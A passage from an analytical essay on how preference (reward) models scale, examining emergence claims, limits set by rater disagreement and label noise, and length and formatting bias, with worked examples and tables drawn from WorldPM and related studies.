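where N is the number of parameters. According to this formula, a model ten times larger has a loss about 9% lower. The fit explains 98.9% of the variation in the losses. That sounds impressive, but five points on a steadily falling curve will give a high figure for many formulas, and this one has no constant for irreducible loss.

Their results also show that such a fit can reveal little about human preferences. After further training on human rankings, the POLAR models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences about equally well. The loss in the formula measures how well a model identifies which answers have the same source, so it can keep falling while accuracy on human judgements stays the same.

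### Is this emergence?

Wang and colleagues call the objective results emergence, meaning improvement that appears only above some model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) popularized the idea with a collection of tasks on which small language models performed at chance and large ones did much better. Emergence would make small trial runs useless for predicting what a large preference model can do.

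The best-known objection, from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), is that a harsh scoring rule can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer has five tokens and earns credit only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from about 3% to 59%. Steady improvement on each token then appears as a sharp bend in a graph of fully correct answers.

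They tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. They also reviewed the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92% involved one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already reported a similar result in an appendix, where small models whose accuracy was still at chance on some tasks were improving on a continuous measure of loss.

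This objection does not apply directly to *WorldPM*. The Bradley-Terry loss is continuous and falls even when a model improves only slightly, so it should have revealed any slow progress in the smaller models. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss went up instead.

A version of the problem may return, though, because the claim is about the slope of a curve, and sorting curves into "falling" and "not falling" is itself an all-or-nothing rule. For example, two models might rank 57% and 65% of pairs correctly throughout training. Both become more confident as they train, and the typical gap between the scores each model gives the two items in a pair grows from 0.3 to 0.6.

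| Score gap | Loss at 57% accuracy | Loss at 65% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.683 | 0.659 |
| 0.6 | 0.695 | 0.647 |

The first model's loss rises because it has become overconfident, while the second model's loss falls, even though neither model has changed how it ranks any pair. A modest, gradual accuracy advantage for larger models could therefore look like failure at one size and success at another on a graph of the loss.

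Wang and colleagues' analysis of style provides a partial check on this. They multiplied the scores by a constant that minimises the loss on the test set, which shrinks the scores of an overconfident model. They say the main trends held across the test sets after this correction, so overconfidence probably doesn't fully explain them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also name two causes unrelated to the scoring rule: too few test questions and too few large models. The second is a serious problem for *WorldPM*, which has no model between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 does come in an intermediate size, and Dou and colleagues used a version with 32 billion. Three sizes from one family are too few to show whether there is a threshold or where it lies. The mixed results at 7 billion look more like a gradual transition, in which easier test sets begin to improve first.

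Repeated runs would help as well. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models trained on addition fell into distinct clusters of good and bad performance depending on the random seed, even under a continuous measure. With only one run per size, a difference caused by the seed can look like a threshold in model size. The risk is probably lower for models that start from the same kind of well-trained language model. Repeating the main runs would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues report no repeats.

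### Size, or the underlying language model?

Real thresholds may still exist. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at many points during training. On several tasks, including the exam benchmark MMLU, the models scored at chance until their loss on ordinary text fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. The same bend appeared in a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option.

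Du and colleagues plotted performance against loss on ordinary text and found that models of different sizes followed the same curve. A smaller model with more training could match a larger one. If preference models behave similarly, the important difference between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models may be how much the underlying language model already knew. Forum votes can teach a model that people like correct answers, but the model still needs to recognise a correct answer to a graduate-level physics question. That ability plausibly comes from the original training on text, and the smallest model plausibly lacks it.

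A developer could test this explanation by building preference models of the same size from language models pretrained on different amounts of text, then training each on the same votes. If the objective results improved with the amount of text, parameter count would be the wrong way to describe the threshold.

Work on ordinary language models gives some reason to expect gradual change. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. The re-analysis found no sharp transition on any of the 12 benchmarks. Four of these (GPQA, IFEval, MMLU-Pro and MATH) draw on the same question collections as the objective sets in *WorldPM*. However, those models were answering questions, while a preference model judges answers that other models wrote.

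*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes research that fits a curve between a model's loss on one dataset and its loss on another, then extends the curve to runs with up to about 20 times the computation. This method would also suit the forum experiment, where it would relate the loss on StackExchange pairs to the loss on each test set. A curve fitted to the smaller models would then have to predict the 72-billion-parameter model's results. This would be difficult for GPQA, because the 7-billion-parameter model's loss there rose while its loss on the forum pairs fell.

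### Later work

The 2025 follow-ups tested the finished model or reused parts of the recipe, but did not repeat the three training runs. Dou and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter POLAR model was more accurate, by 5.8 points on average, than a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model further trained on another preference dataset. On science and engineering prompts, POLAR scored 81.0%, while the best of the five models they compared it with, including WorldPM, scored 54.8%.

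The test favoured POLAR, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks against a model that was supposed to be strong on questions with right answers. The test used the top-ranked answer as a reference, and models had to pick the better of the next two. POLAR was trained to compare answers with a reference. The other models were not, although Dou and colleagues tried them with and without the reference and kept the better score. The labels also came from rankings, so even on a science prompt, one answer was not necessarily right and the other wrong.

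*Skywork-Reward-V2* concludes that adding more preference pairs does not produce scaling on its own. Its developers trained preference models on nearly all the popular public datasets, separately and combined, and none did as well as models trained on their own curated mixture. This need not contradict the forum results. Their combined data came from many sources with different standards, whereas StackExchange is one network with fairly consistent habits. They also compared average benchmark scores instead of measuring how performance changed as data grew.

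In the notes published with *WorldPM-72B*, Qwen argues that the subjective results are flat because a subjective judgement averages over many qualities. On this account, more training brings the model closer to the raters on some qualities and further from them on others, and the changes cancel out. The mathematics prompts in Chatbot Arena could test this. The 72-billion-parameter model kept improving on mathematics with known answers, so if this explanation is right, its loss on the votes for those prompts should also fall, while its loss on other prompts rises. If the loss is flat even on the mathematics prompts, the votes themselves become the most likely cause.

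## How far does disagreement between people limit learning?

Two people who compare the same answers can choose differently for three reasons. One of them may have made a mistake, such as misreading an answer or clicking carelessly. They may have lasting differences in taste, so each would make the same choice again. Or the answers may be about equally good, so both people choose almost at random. Checking the raters' work reduces mistakes, and knowing who is judging helps predict choices that come from lasting differences in taste, but nothing can reliably predict choices that are almost random.

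A tally of votes can't distinguish careless labeling from real disagreement. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a simple model of careless work in which an annotator either labels at random or follows the true preference probability. Suppose everyone who pays attention prefers answer A, but 70% of the labels are random. A then gets all of the attentive 30% and half of the random 70%, for a total of 65% of the votes. It would get the same share if everyone paid attention and 65% of people preferred it.

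*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking whether raters give the same judgement at a later time, under a different framing and with the answers in a different order. Differences between raters count as preference if each rater is consistent, while variation from raters who contradict themselves counts as an artefact. Repeating questions would help to separate the two, but most preference datasets don't include such repeats.

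### The lowest possible loss

Suppose 65% of raters prefer answer A, and the model knows nothing about who is judging. Its best strategy is to give A a probability of 0.65. Its average Bradley-Terry loss is then

−0.65 ln 0.65 − 0.35 ln 0.35 = 0.647

If 65% of raters prefer response A, a model gets the lowest loss by predicting A with 65% probability. The highest possible accuracy is also 65%, which the model reaches by always choosing A. If 80% of raters prefer A, the lowest loss is 0.500 and the highest accuracy is 80%.

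Overconfidence can raise a model's loss above that of random guessing. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 when only 65% of raters prefer A still has an accuracy of 65%, but its loss is 0.874.

Disagreement alone can therefore explain why a loss curve levels off, but not why it rises. For a rise, the model's probabilities have to get worse. If it still ranks the answers as the test raters do, it must be getting overconfident. (It could also be learning a ranking that the test raters don't share, as in the earlier example of forum users and test raters with opposite majorities.)

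Pooling votes into a single label can make a model overconfident. Suppose again that 65% of individuals prefer A, but each training label is the majority verdict of 11 people. A wins 85% of these votes, so a model that learns the labels perfectly gives A a probability of 0.85. Its loss on individual votes is 0.772. StackExchange labels pool votes in roughly this way, whereas each Chatbot Arena label comes from one visitor. The real effect is probably smaller than in this example because many forum answers get only a few votes. The main trends in *WorldPM* also remained after a correction for overconfidence.

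The floor of 0.647 also assumes that every pair splits 65 to 35. If raters are instead unanimous on 30% of pairs and evenly split on the other 70%, the accuracy ceiling is still 65%, but a model that can tell the two kinds of pair apart could reach a loss as low as 0.485.

### What rater agreement says about the ceiling

Most projects report how often two raters agree, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines as the probability that two randomly chosen judges agree on a randomly chosen question. The highest accuracy a model could reach is usually above this agreement rate. When raters split 65 to 35, two of them agree only 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), but a model that always picks the majority's answer matches 65% of votes.

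If two raters agree on a share a of pairs, a model's accuracy ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. The ceiling equals a when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and it reaches the upper value when the level of disagreement is the same on every pair. In the 2020 summarisation experiments, two labelers agreed on 66.9% of the news summaries, which puts the ceiling between 66.9% and 79.1%. The larger model matched 66.5% of labels, so it may be almost at the ceiling or as much as 12.6 percentage points below it.

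The best available evidence for Chatbot Arena is a small check in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Two graduate students at Berkeley, acting as experts, re-judged 160 votes on GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B and 160 on GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo. They did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair, using a search engine to check facts. GPT-4-Turbo won most of the time against both models, so judges would often agree even if they picked it as often as they did without regard to the particular answers. The last column of the table gives the agreement expected from those win rates alone, ignoring ties.

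| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Judges compared | Agreement | Expected from win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% |

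The Arena researchers regard this as good agreement and support for the quality of the votes. They attribute most disagreement between the experts to prompts without a single right answer, and most of the extra disagreement between experts and voters to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But much of the raw agreement comes from the uneven matches, and in one row agreement is lower than we would expect from the win rates alone. Pairs from two similarly strong models are probably much harder to agree on.

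Outsiders may never match the voters very closely. Visitors to the site write their own prompts, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, and they may know things about what they wanted that the prompt leaves out. A preference model lacks that information too, so the experts' agreement with the voters is a better guide to the ceiling on its accuracy than their agreement with each other.

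### Agreement after filtering

HelpSteer2 used trained annotators, and its published agreement is much higher. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports an initial weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The team then clarified its guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three most similar of up to five ratings per answer.

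| Data | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| MultiPref, another preference dataset, all annotators | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences, all annotators | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings, at first | 0.465 |
| The same ratings, after better guidelines and removal of annotators | 0.706 |
| The same ratings, last reported value | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, direct comparisons of the same kind of answers | 0.878 |

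The first two rows come from *Diverging Preferences* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), who obtained the individual annotations, including those left out of the original release. The last row comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), whose own data also exceed 0.8 in every subset. Although some rows concern ratings of single answers and others preferences between two, part of the high agreement in the lower rows must come from discarding ratings from people who disagreed. Clearer guidelines can make people more consistent, but dropping outlying ratings raises measured agreement without changing how much people differ.

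In *WorldPM*, the forum-trained models stopped improving both on Chatbot Arena, where each label is a single vote from an anonymous visitor, and on HelpSteer2, where the labels had been filtered. They also stopped improving on RMB, where GPT-4 did most of the labelling. If disagreement between raters were the main reason they stopped improving, results on the more consistent labels should have shown a clearer trend.

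### Is there room left to improve?

On Chatbot Arena, other models have shown that there is. The comparison in *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses the same set of Arena votes as *WorldPM*.

| Model | Agreement with Arena votes |
|---|---|
| Eight earlier open preference models | 59.2% to 64.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 65.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 67.6% |
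| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion parameters | 69.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 70.6% |

The 7-billion-parameter forum model reached about 63% accuracy after 2 million pairs. A model of similar size trained on different data reached 70.6%, so disagreement among voters did not cap accuracy at 63%. Since the accuracy ceiling must be at least about 70.6%, the lowest possible loss on these votes is at most 0.606, and it could be well below that.

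Nobody knows how much room for improvement remains above 70.6%. To measure it, several visitors would have to vote on each pair. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a study of emotion labels, sensibly splits each item's raters into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group and tests the model on the other, because a ceiling fitted to the test labels would partly fit their noise. If a model beats the ceiling, the study treats this as a warning of a faulty estimate, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures, rather than as evidence that the model is superhuman.

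Graphic design is a clearly subjective field in which disagreement puts a ceiling on learning. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had five professional designers per prompt compare images from four image generators. Before training anything, they tested whether the judgements differed from random rankings on three measures: how similar the designers' rankings were, how large the majorities were, and how often majorities went in circles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). On all nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, at least two of the three measures ruled out random rating. Overall agreement was close to that for people's tastes in food and films.

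None of the nine existing AI judges and scoring models tested agreed with the designers' majority more than 55% of the time on average. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%. The designers disagreed a lot, which limited accuracy at predicting a single designer to an estimated 74.1%, but the models were still far from that limit.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues examined why annotators disagree, using about 10,000 pairs of answers from MultiPref, with four annotators each, and 12,000 from HelpSteer2, with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Three of the researchers then labelled the apparent causes of disagreement in 50 diverging pairs from each dataset, allowing several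 causes per pair.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer is | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Factual errors or other faults in an answer | 14% | 24% |

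Disagreements about refusals were also common in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and should not be treated as noise.

Their table supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, that the answers differed in ways about which people could reasonably disagree. It doesn't show that the same annotator would prefer the shorter answer again, because nobody judged a pair twice. An annotator who chose the shorter answer might have a lasting preference for brevity, or might have found the two equally good and chosen by length because it was the most visible difference. The researchers also agreed only moderately when they labeled the causes of disagreement (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

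The experiments in the same work are better evidence of how preference models treat contested pairs. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the majority label of each MultiPref pair gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed, and still 0.66 when most annotators had called the pair a tie. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58, as expected, because majority labels hide the size of the minority. But even that model gave its higher-scored answer about the same average probability on diverging pairs as on pairs with high agreement.

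Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify the pairs on which people strongly disagreed. The ordinary models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then trained models that predict a mean and a spread for each answer's score. On HelpSteer2, the best version scored 0.58 on the disagreement test, and its accuracy was 68.4%, against 68.3% for the ordinary model. The result on MultiPref was similar, with a disagreement score of 0.62 and an accuracy of 66.4%. So the model learned something about which pairs were contested without getting better at predicting individual votes.

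That is roughly what the arithmetic predicts. Information that annotators are evenly split on a pair can lower a model's loss by making it less confident, but it can't help the model predict the next vote. Later work has found similar benefits. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), models trained on how strongly annotators preferred an answer became less confident on ambiguous pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that modeling the spread in preferences improved accuracy as well as predicted probabilities, but in a simulation with five votes per pair and extra labels for single answers.

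### Noise in training and noise in testing

A model can learn what most people prefer even when some of its training labels are randomly wrong. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and a faulty interface then flips 20% of the labels at random. A still gets 68% of the labels (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so with enough similar pairs a model can still learn that A is better. But the majority's lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18, so as a rule of thumb the model needs about 2.8 times as many labels to detect it equally well.

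More data can therefore make up for random errors in the training labels. In a simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), small networks trained on more heavily corrupted comparisons made worse choices on a clean test. In principle, a developer who knows how often each kind of label flips can also correct the training loss, so that with enough noisy data the model reaches the same solution as with clean data. But according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), those rates are difficult to estimate for preference models, and methods that rely on them can be brittle.

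Neither remedy works for errors that most raters share. If voters regularly fall for confident but wrong proofs, ten times as many votes will teach the model to prefer such proofs more reliably.

Errors in the test labels are different because more training doesn't remove them. If 20% of test labels are flipped at random, a model that is right 70% of the time appears to be right 62% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 68% of the time. A 10-point improvement therefore looks like 6 points. Frick and colleagues argue that their large set of Arena votes reduces the effect of individual label noise. The votes do measure accuracy to within about half a point, but they don't raise the highest accuracy a model can appear to reach. Random test noise shrinks a scaling trend without removing it, and with so many pairs a 6-point improvement would still be easy to see.

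Mistakes that voters share could do more damage, because they would penalise a model for learning to recognise correct answers. Wang and colleagues give two examples from Chatbot Arena. One is the bogus divisibility proof described earlier. In the other, a visitor asked for a short script that copies a link's text when the user hovers over it and presses Alt+C. The visitor chose a script that can't work, because it looks for the link under a made-up name, over a longer one that does work. The preference model scored the broken script at −0.66 and the working one at 1.42, for a loss of 2.20. The visitor may have voted for brevity, or may not have run either script. In a third pair, Wang and colleagues could not tell which answer was better.

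These examples show that bad votes exist, and the expert check suggests that they aren't rare, but they probably don't explain the whole flat curve. About 16% of the Arena pairs have mathematics prompts. Even if voters chose a wrong answer over a right one in a fifth of those, only about 3% of the test set would be affected. Bad votes on programming and factual questions would add to that, but nobody has counted them.

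### How noisy are the forum votes?

Wang and colleagues initially suspected that their training data was very noisy, and ran three tests in which they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on selected forum pairs.

Pairs in which one answer barely beat the other, such as by two votes to one, were still useful training data. Models trained on pairs with a margin of 1 or 2 votes matched 63.1% of Arena votes, compared with 62.5% for models trained on margins of 11 or more. On the correctness sets, the figures were 59.4% and 60.5%. With the larger margins, RewardBench scores rose from 79.9% to 85.2%, while RM-Bench scores fell from 75.2% to 71.1%.

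This fits the idea that random errors average out over many pairs. It may also mean that the margin is a poor measure of how much people agree, because a popular question gets more readers, and therefore larger margins, than an obscure one with equally clear answers. The results are all accuracies, so they don't show whether training on large margins made the model more confident.

For the second test, the researchers used an existing 72-billion-parameter preference model to score pairs of answers from two question-and-answer sites, StackExchange and Quora. They removed the pairs where the model gave the higher score to the answer with fewer votes.

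| Test set | Quora, all pairs | Quora, filtered | StackExchange, all pairs | StackExchange, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 60.2% | 62.2% | 62.8% | 63.5% |
| Correctness sets | 57.7% | 62.9% | 62.1% | 64.1% |
| RMB | 66.1% | 76.1% | 76.7% | 76.3% |
| RewardBench | 69.0% | 85.4% | 84.4% | 84.9% |
| RM-Bench | 60.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 73.5% |

Filtering raised the Quora results by an average of 9.4 points and the StackExchange results by 0.8. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to StackExchange's stricter quality control. Filtering a larger StackExchange sample with two preference models at once helped only a little more.

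However, besides removing noise, this kind of filter in effect trains the new model on the filtering model's opinions, because it keeps only the labels that the filtering model agrees with. If all the Quora votes had been coin tosses, the filter would still keep about half the pairs, and these would make good training data because their labels would all match a strong preference model's choices. This effect would also explain why the two forums gave such similar results after filtering. The large gain for Quora suggests that its raw votes were a worse guide to the benchmarks than StackExchange's, but it doesn't show whether those votes were random or reflected different tastes.

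In the third test, a model trained on the StackExchange pairs that the filter had most strongly rejected matched only 37.3% of Arena votes and 35.0% of the labels in the correctness sets. Reversing all its choices would raise these scores to 62.7% and 65.0%, almost the same as those of models trained on the pairs that the filter had kept. Wang and colleagues infer that the rejected pairs express genuine human preferences in the opposite direction, rather than noise.

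The mirror image doesn't support this inference, because the selection would have produced it anyway. Every rejected pair has a label opposite to the filtering model's choice, so a model trained on these pairs will learn to reverse the filter's preferences whether the votes came from people with unusual tastes, careless readers or coin tosses. The result on the correctness sets makes the preference interpretation look even less likely as a general account. The reversed model preferred the wrong answer about two times in three, and few StackExchange users are likely to want wrong answers to mathematics and science questions.

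Having new raters judge the rejected pairs could settle the matter. If they mostly agreed with the original votes, the filter would be missing a real preference. If they mostly agreed with the filter, the original votes would look like errors. If they split evenly, the two answers would probably be about equally good or appeal to different people.

### Telling the model who is judging

The floor of 0.647 applies to a model that isn't told which rater is voting. Identifying the rater can lower the floor, by an amount that depends on why raters disagree. If 65% of raters always prefer A and 35% always prefer B, a model told each rater's group can predict every vote, and the floor drops to zero. If the split comes from random errors that all raters make equally often, identifying the rater doesn't help and the floor stays at 0.647. In an intermediate case, about 69% of raters belong to a group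 that prefers A 90% of the time, and the rest belong to a group that prefers B 90% of the time. A still gets 65% of votes overall, but a model told each rater's group has a floor of 0.325 and an accuracy ceiling of 90%.

These methods vary in how much they learn about each person. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns one shared set of scores plus a trust value for each rater. A positive value means the rater tends to follow the shared scores, zero means the rater's labels carry no information, and a negative value means the rater reliably reverses the scores. Someone who reverses every label is as informative as someone who gets every label right. But reversing all the scores and all the trust values leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data alone can't show which group is reversing the labels. The method also can't represent someone who agrees with the majority about code but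 not about poetry.

*PEBS* (2026) criticizes pooled training for fitting an average rater who may not correspond to any real person. It uses shrinkage, a classical statistical technique, to adjust the preference model's predictions for each rater. The more labels a person has provided, the more their estimate relies on their own choices rather than the average.

Another approach is to give the model a written description of the person. The benchmark *PersonaFeedback* (2025) tests whether models can pick the answer that best suits a particular user, and includes a condition with no information about that user. Comparing accuracy with and without the description directly measures how much it helps. But the task is designed around personal differences, so the description would probably help less on everyday prompts.

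None of this shows how far the floor would fall on Chatbot Arena or HelpSteer2, and the existing data make that hard to estimate. The Arena test set has about 2.6 votes per person, far too few to learn someone's tastes. With shrinkage, a model would treat almost everyone as average. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 annotators, and any two of them rarely rated the same answers, so it is hard to tell whether two people differ in taste or just saw different material. A useful dataset would give everyone on a panel the same prompts, as the design study did with its two panels of five designers, but it would also repeat questions and include many more raters.

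## Can length and formatting preferences explain the missing trend?

Wang and colleagues think the flat subjective curves may hide real progress, because a rater weighs usefulness, relevance, conciseness and other qualities in a single label, and gains on some qualities offset losses on others. The same argument appears in Qwen's notes on the model.

Suppose raters decide 70% of the pairs in a test set by content and the other 30% by length, favouring the longer answer. As the preference model trains, it gets better at judging content and loses its initial bias toward long answers.

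| Pairs | Agreement early in training | Agreement late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Content decides (70% of pairs) | 70% | 80% |
| Length decides (30% of pairs) | 80% | 55% |
| All pairs | 73.0% | 72.5% |

The model has become a much better judge of content, yet its overall accuracy has dropped by half a point.

This argument is hard to refute in its general form, because a long enough list of unmeasured qualities could fit any curve. A flat curve also requires the gains and losses to balance, which would be a coincidence on one test set and a bigger coincidence on three with different kinds of judges. Wang and colleagues therefore examined style, meaning length and formatting, which are easy to count.

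### How style control works

The method comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to visitors' votes. A language model that writes long, heavily formatted answers might rank highly without being more correct. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group behind the site, added style to the fit as a separate influence on the vote. Wang and colleagues adapted the method to test preference models:

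1. Count four features of each answer: its tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. The last three come from Markdown, the notation chatbots use for formatting.
2. For each feature, divide the difference between the two answers by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. Then normalise the results so that the features are on comparable scales.
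3. Combine the preference model's score gap, D, with the four style gaps, Z, to get R = αD + βZ, where β contains one weight per feature.
4. Choose the weights that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on the test set, and use R instead of the score gap to predict each label.

For example, a preference model might score the shorter of two answers 0.4 points higher, which gives it a 60% chance of winning. If the raters in that test set like long answers, the fitted style term might be −0.5 for this pair. With α = 1, R is −0.1 and the shorter answer's predicted chance of winning falls to 47.5%. Style control therefore leaves the raters' preference for length in the labels and adds it to the prediction, so a preference model no longer loses accuracy for lacking that preference.

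In the Arena votes, length mattered far more than formatting. LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three kinds of formatting. If the features were normalised to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%, while the same advantage in lists raises it to less than 51%. Correcting for length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

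LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. A longer answer may win because it includes a useful explanation, in which case the fit attributes part of the answer's quality to its style.

Style features can also have the opposite effect, making a preference model look better at distinguishing good responses from bad ones than it is. Wang and colleagues published results with and without style control for preference models trained on existing datasets. The accuracies below are for a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on HelpSteer2.

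| Test set | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| RMB helpfulness | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| MATH | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| OffsetBias | 63.8% | 78.9% |
| RM-Bench chat | 51.9% | 78.3% |

On RM-Bench chat, the model alone was barely better than guessing. Five fitted weights could add 26 points only if length or formatting predicted many of the labels. A style-controlled accuracy therefore measures the preference model and the style features together, and readers would need the accuracy of the features alone to know what the model contributed. The effect is much smaller on the subjective sets. On Arena votes, style control added between 0.5 and 3.0 points across the 12 preference models in these comparisons.

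### How reliance on length changed during training

To measure how much a preference model relies on length, Wang and colleagues used the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Here the variables are whether the model prefers answer A and whether A is the longer answer. If n₁₁ counts the pairs where both are true, n₀₀ those where neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ those where only one is, then

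φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁. × n₀. × n.₁ × n.₀)

where the terms under the root are the row and column totals. A value of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the model always prefers the longer answer. When the two answers appear in random order, φ is about 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs on which the model picks the longer one. A model that picks it 70% of the time has a φ of 0.4.

On held-out forum pairs, votes correlated positively with length. Wang and colleagues consider this natural, since a longer reply often took more effort to write. The models' choices correlated more strongly with length than the votes did, but this correlation tended to weaken as data and model size increased. The pattern was the same for Markdown, with weaker correlations.

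They then split the pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Very early in training, accuracy was about 82% where the longer answer had won and 57% where the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed roughly constant, while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Nearly all the later improvement in predicting forum votes therefore came from learning when a shorter answer is better.

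φ can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose the longer answer won 60% of the forum pairs, which gives the votes a φ of 0.20. With accuracies of 82% on those pairs and 57% on the rest, the model picks the longer answer 66% of the time, for a φ of 0.33. If accuracy on the rest rises to 67%, φ drops to 0.25 and overall accuracy rises from 72% to 76%.

Wang and colleagues interpret the gap between the models and the votes as over-reliance on style, but even an ideal model would show some gap. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time and the model has no other information, it is most accurate when it always picks the longer answer, which gives a φ of 1. The decline in φ is better evidence than the gap because it indicates that the models began using other cues.

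The larger models' reliance on length fell toward the forum's own level but never below it, so calling them "style-neutral" would also be misleading. Length can explain the flat curves only if the raters in the subjective test sets favour long answers more than StackExchange voters do. Calculating φ for the labels in each test set would show whether they do.

Size alone does not make a preference model independent of style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results on the full version of RM-Bench, which has easy pairs, where style favours the better answer, and hard pairs, where it favours the worse one. The accuracy of a 340-billion-parameter model from Nvidia fell from 81.0% on the easy pairs to 56.1% on the hard ones. The accuracy of a 20-billion-parameter model from another developer fell less, from 79.4% to 62.8%. The two models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate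 the effect of size, but the much larger model was clearly still affected by style.

### Two AI judges with different instructions

Wang and colleagues also looked for the effect of length in their best-of-256 test, where snapshots of the 7- and 72-billion-parameter preference models picked answers for an AI judge to evaluate. They ran it on the Alpaca Eval and Arena Hard benchmarks.

As training went on, the preference models picked shorter answers, and the 72-billion-parameter model picked shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model. On Alpaca Eval, the 72-billion model's results were best after 600,000 pairs, 4% of the training data. On Arena Hard, its results improved until about 10 million pairs.

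Without a correction for length, Alpaca Eval scores closely followed the length of the selected answers, and the two preference models were hard to tell apart. With the correction, the larger model was clearly better. On Arena Hard, the larger model was better with or without the correction. The judges' instructions may explain this difference. The Arena Hard judge has to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes in the two answers, and then consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. The Alpaca Eval judge has to pick the best output "from a human perspective" after a short explanation, and its instructions don't mention conciseness.

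AlpacaEval's length bias was known by then. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the original designers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because people had shown similar biases in their data. The problem became apparent once developers used the benchmark as a leaderboard.

This comparison is the best support for the idea that a preference model can improve by one subjective standard while getting worse by another. It doesn't prove that mentioning conciseness caused the difference, because the benchmarks also have different questions, and the judge works out its own answer before judging in only one of them. Giving the same judge both sets of instructions, with the same questions and answers, would isolate the cause.

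### What remains after style control

The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models had similar losses on the subjective sets without style control, but the larger model did better on most of them once it was applied. The larger model remained slightly behind on the pairs that GPT-4 had labelled. The benefit from style control also grew with data and model size on Chatbot Arena and RMB, but stayed constant or shrank on the objective and adversarial sets. One would expect this if larger models gave less weight to length while subjective raters still preferred longer responses.

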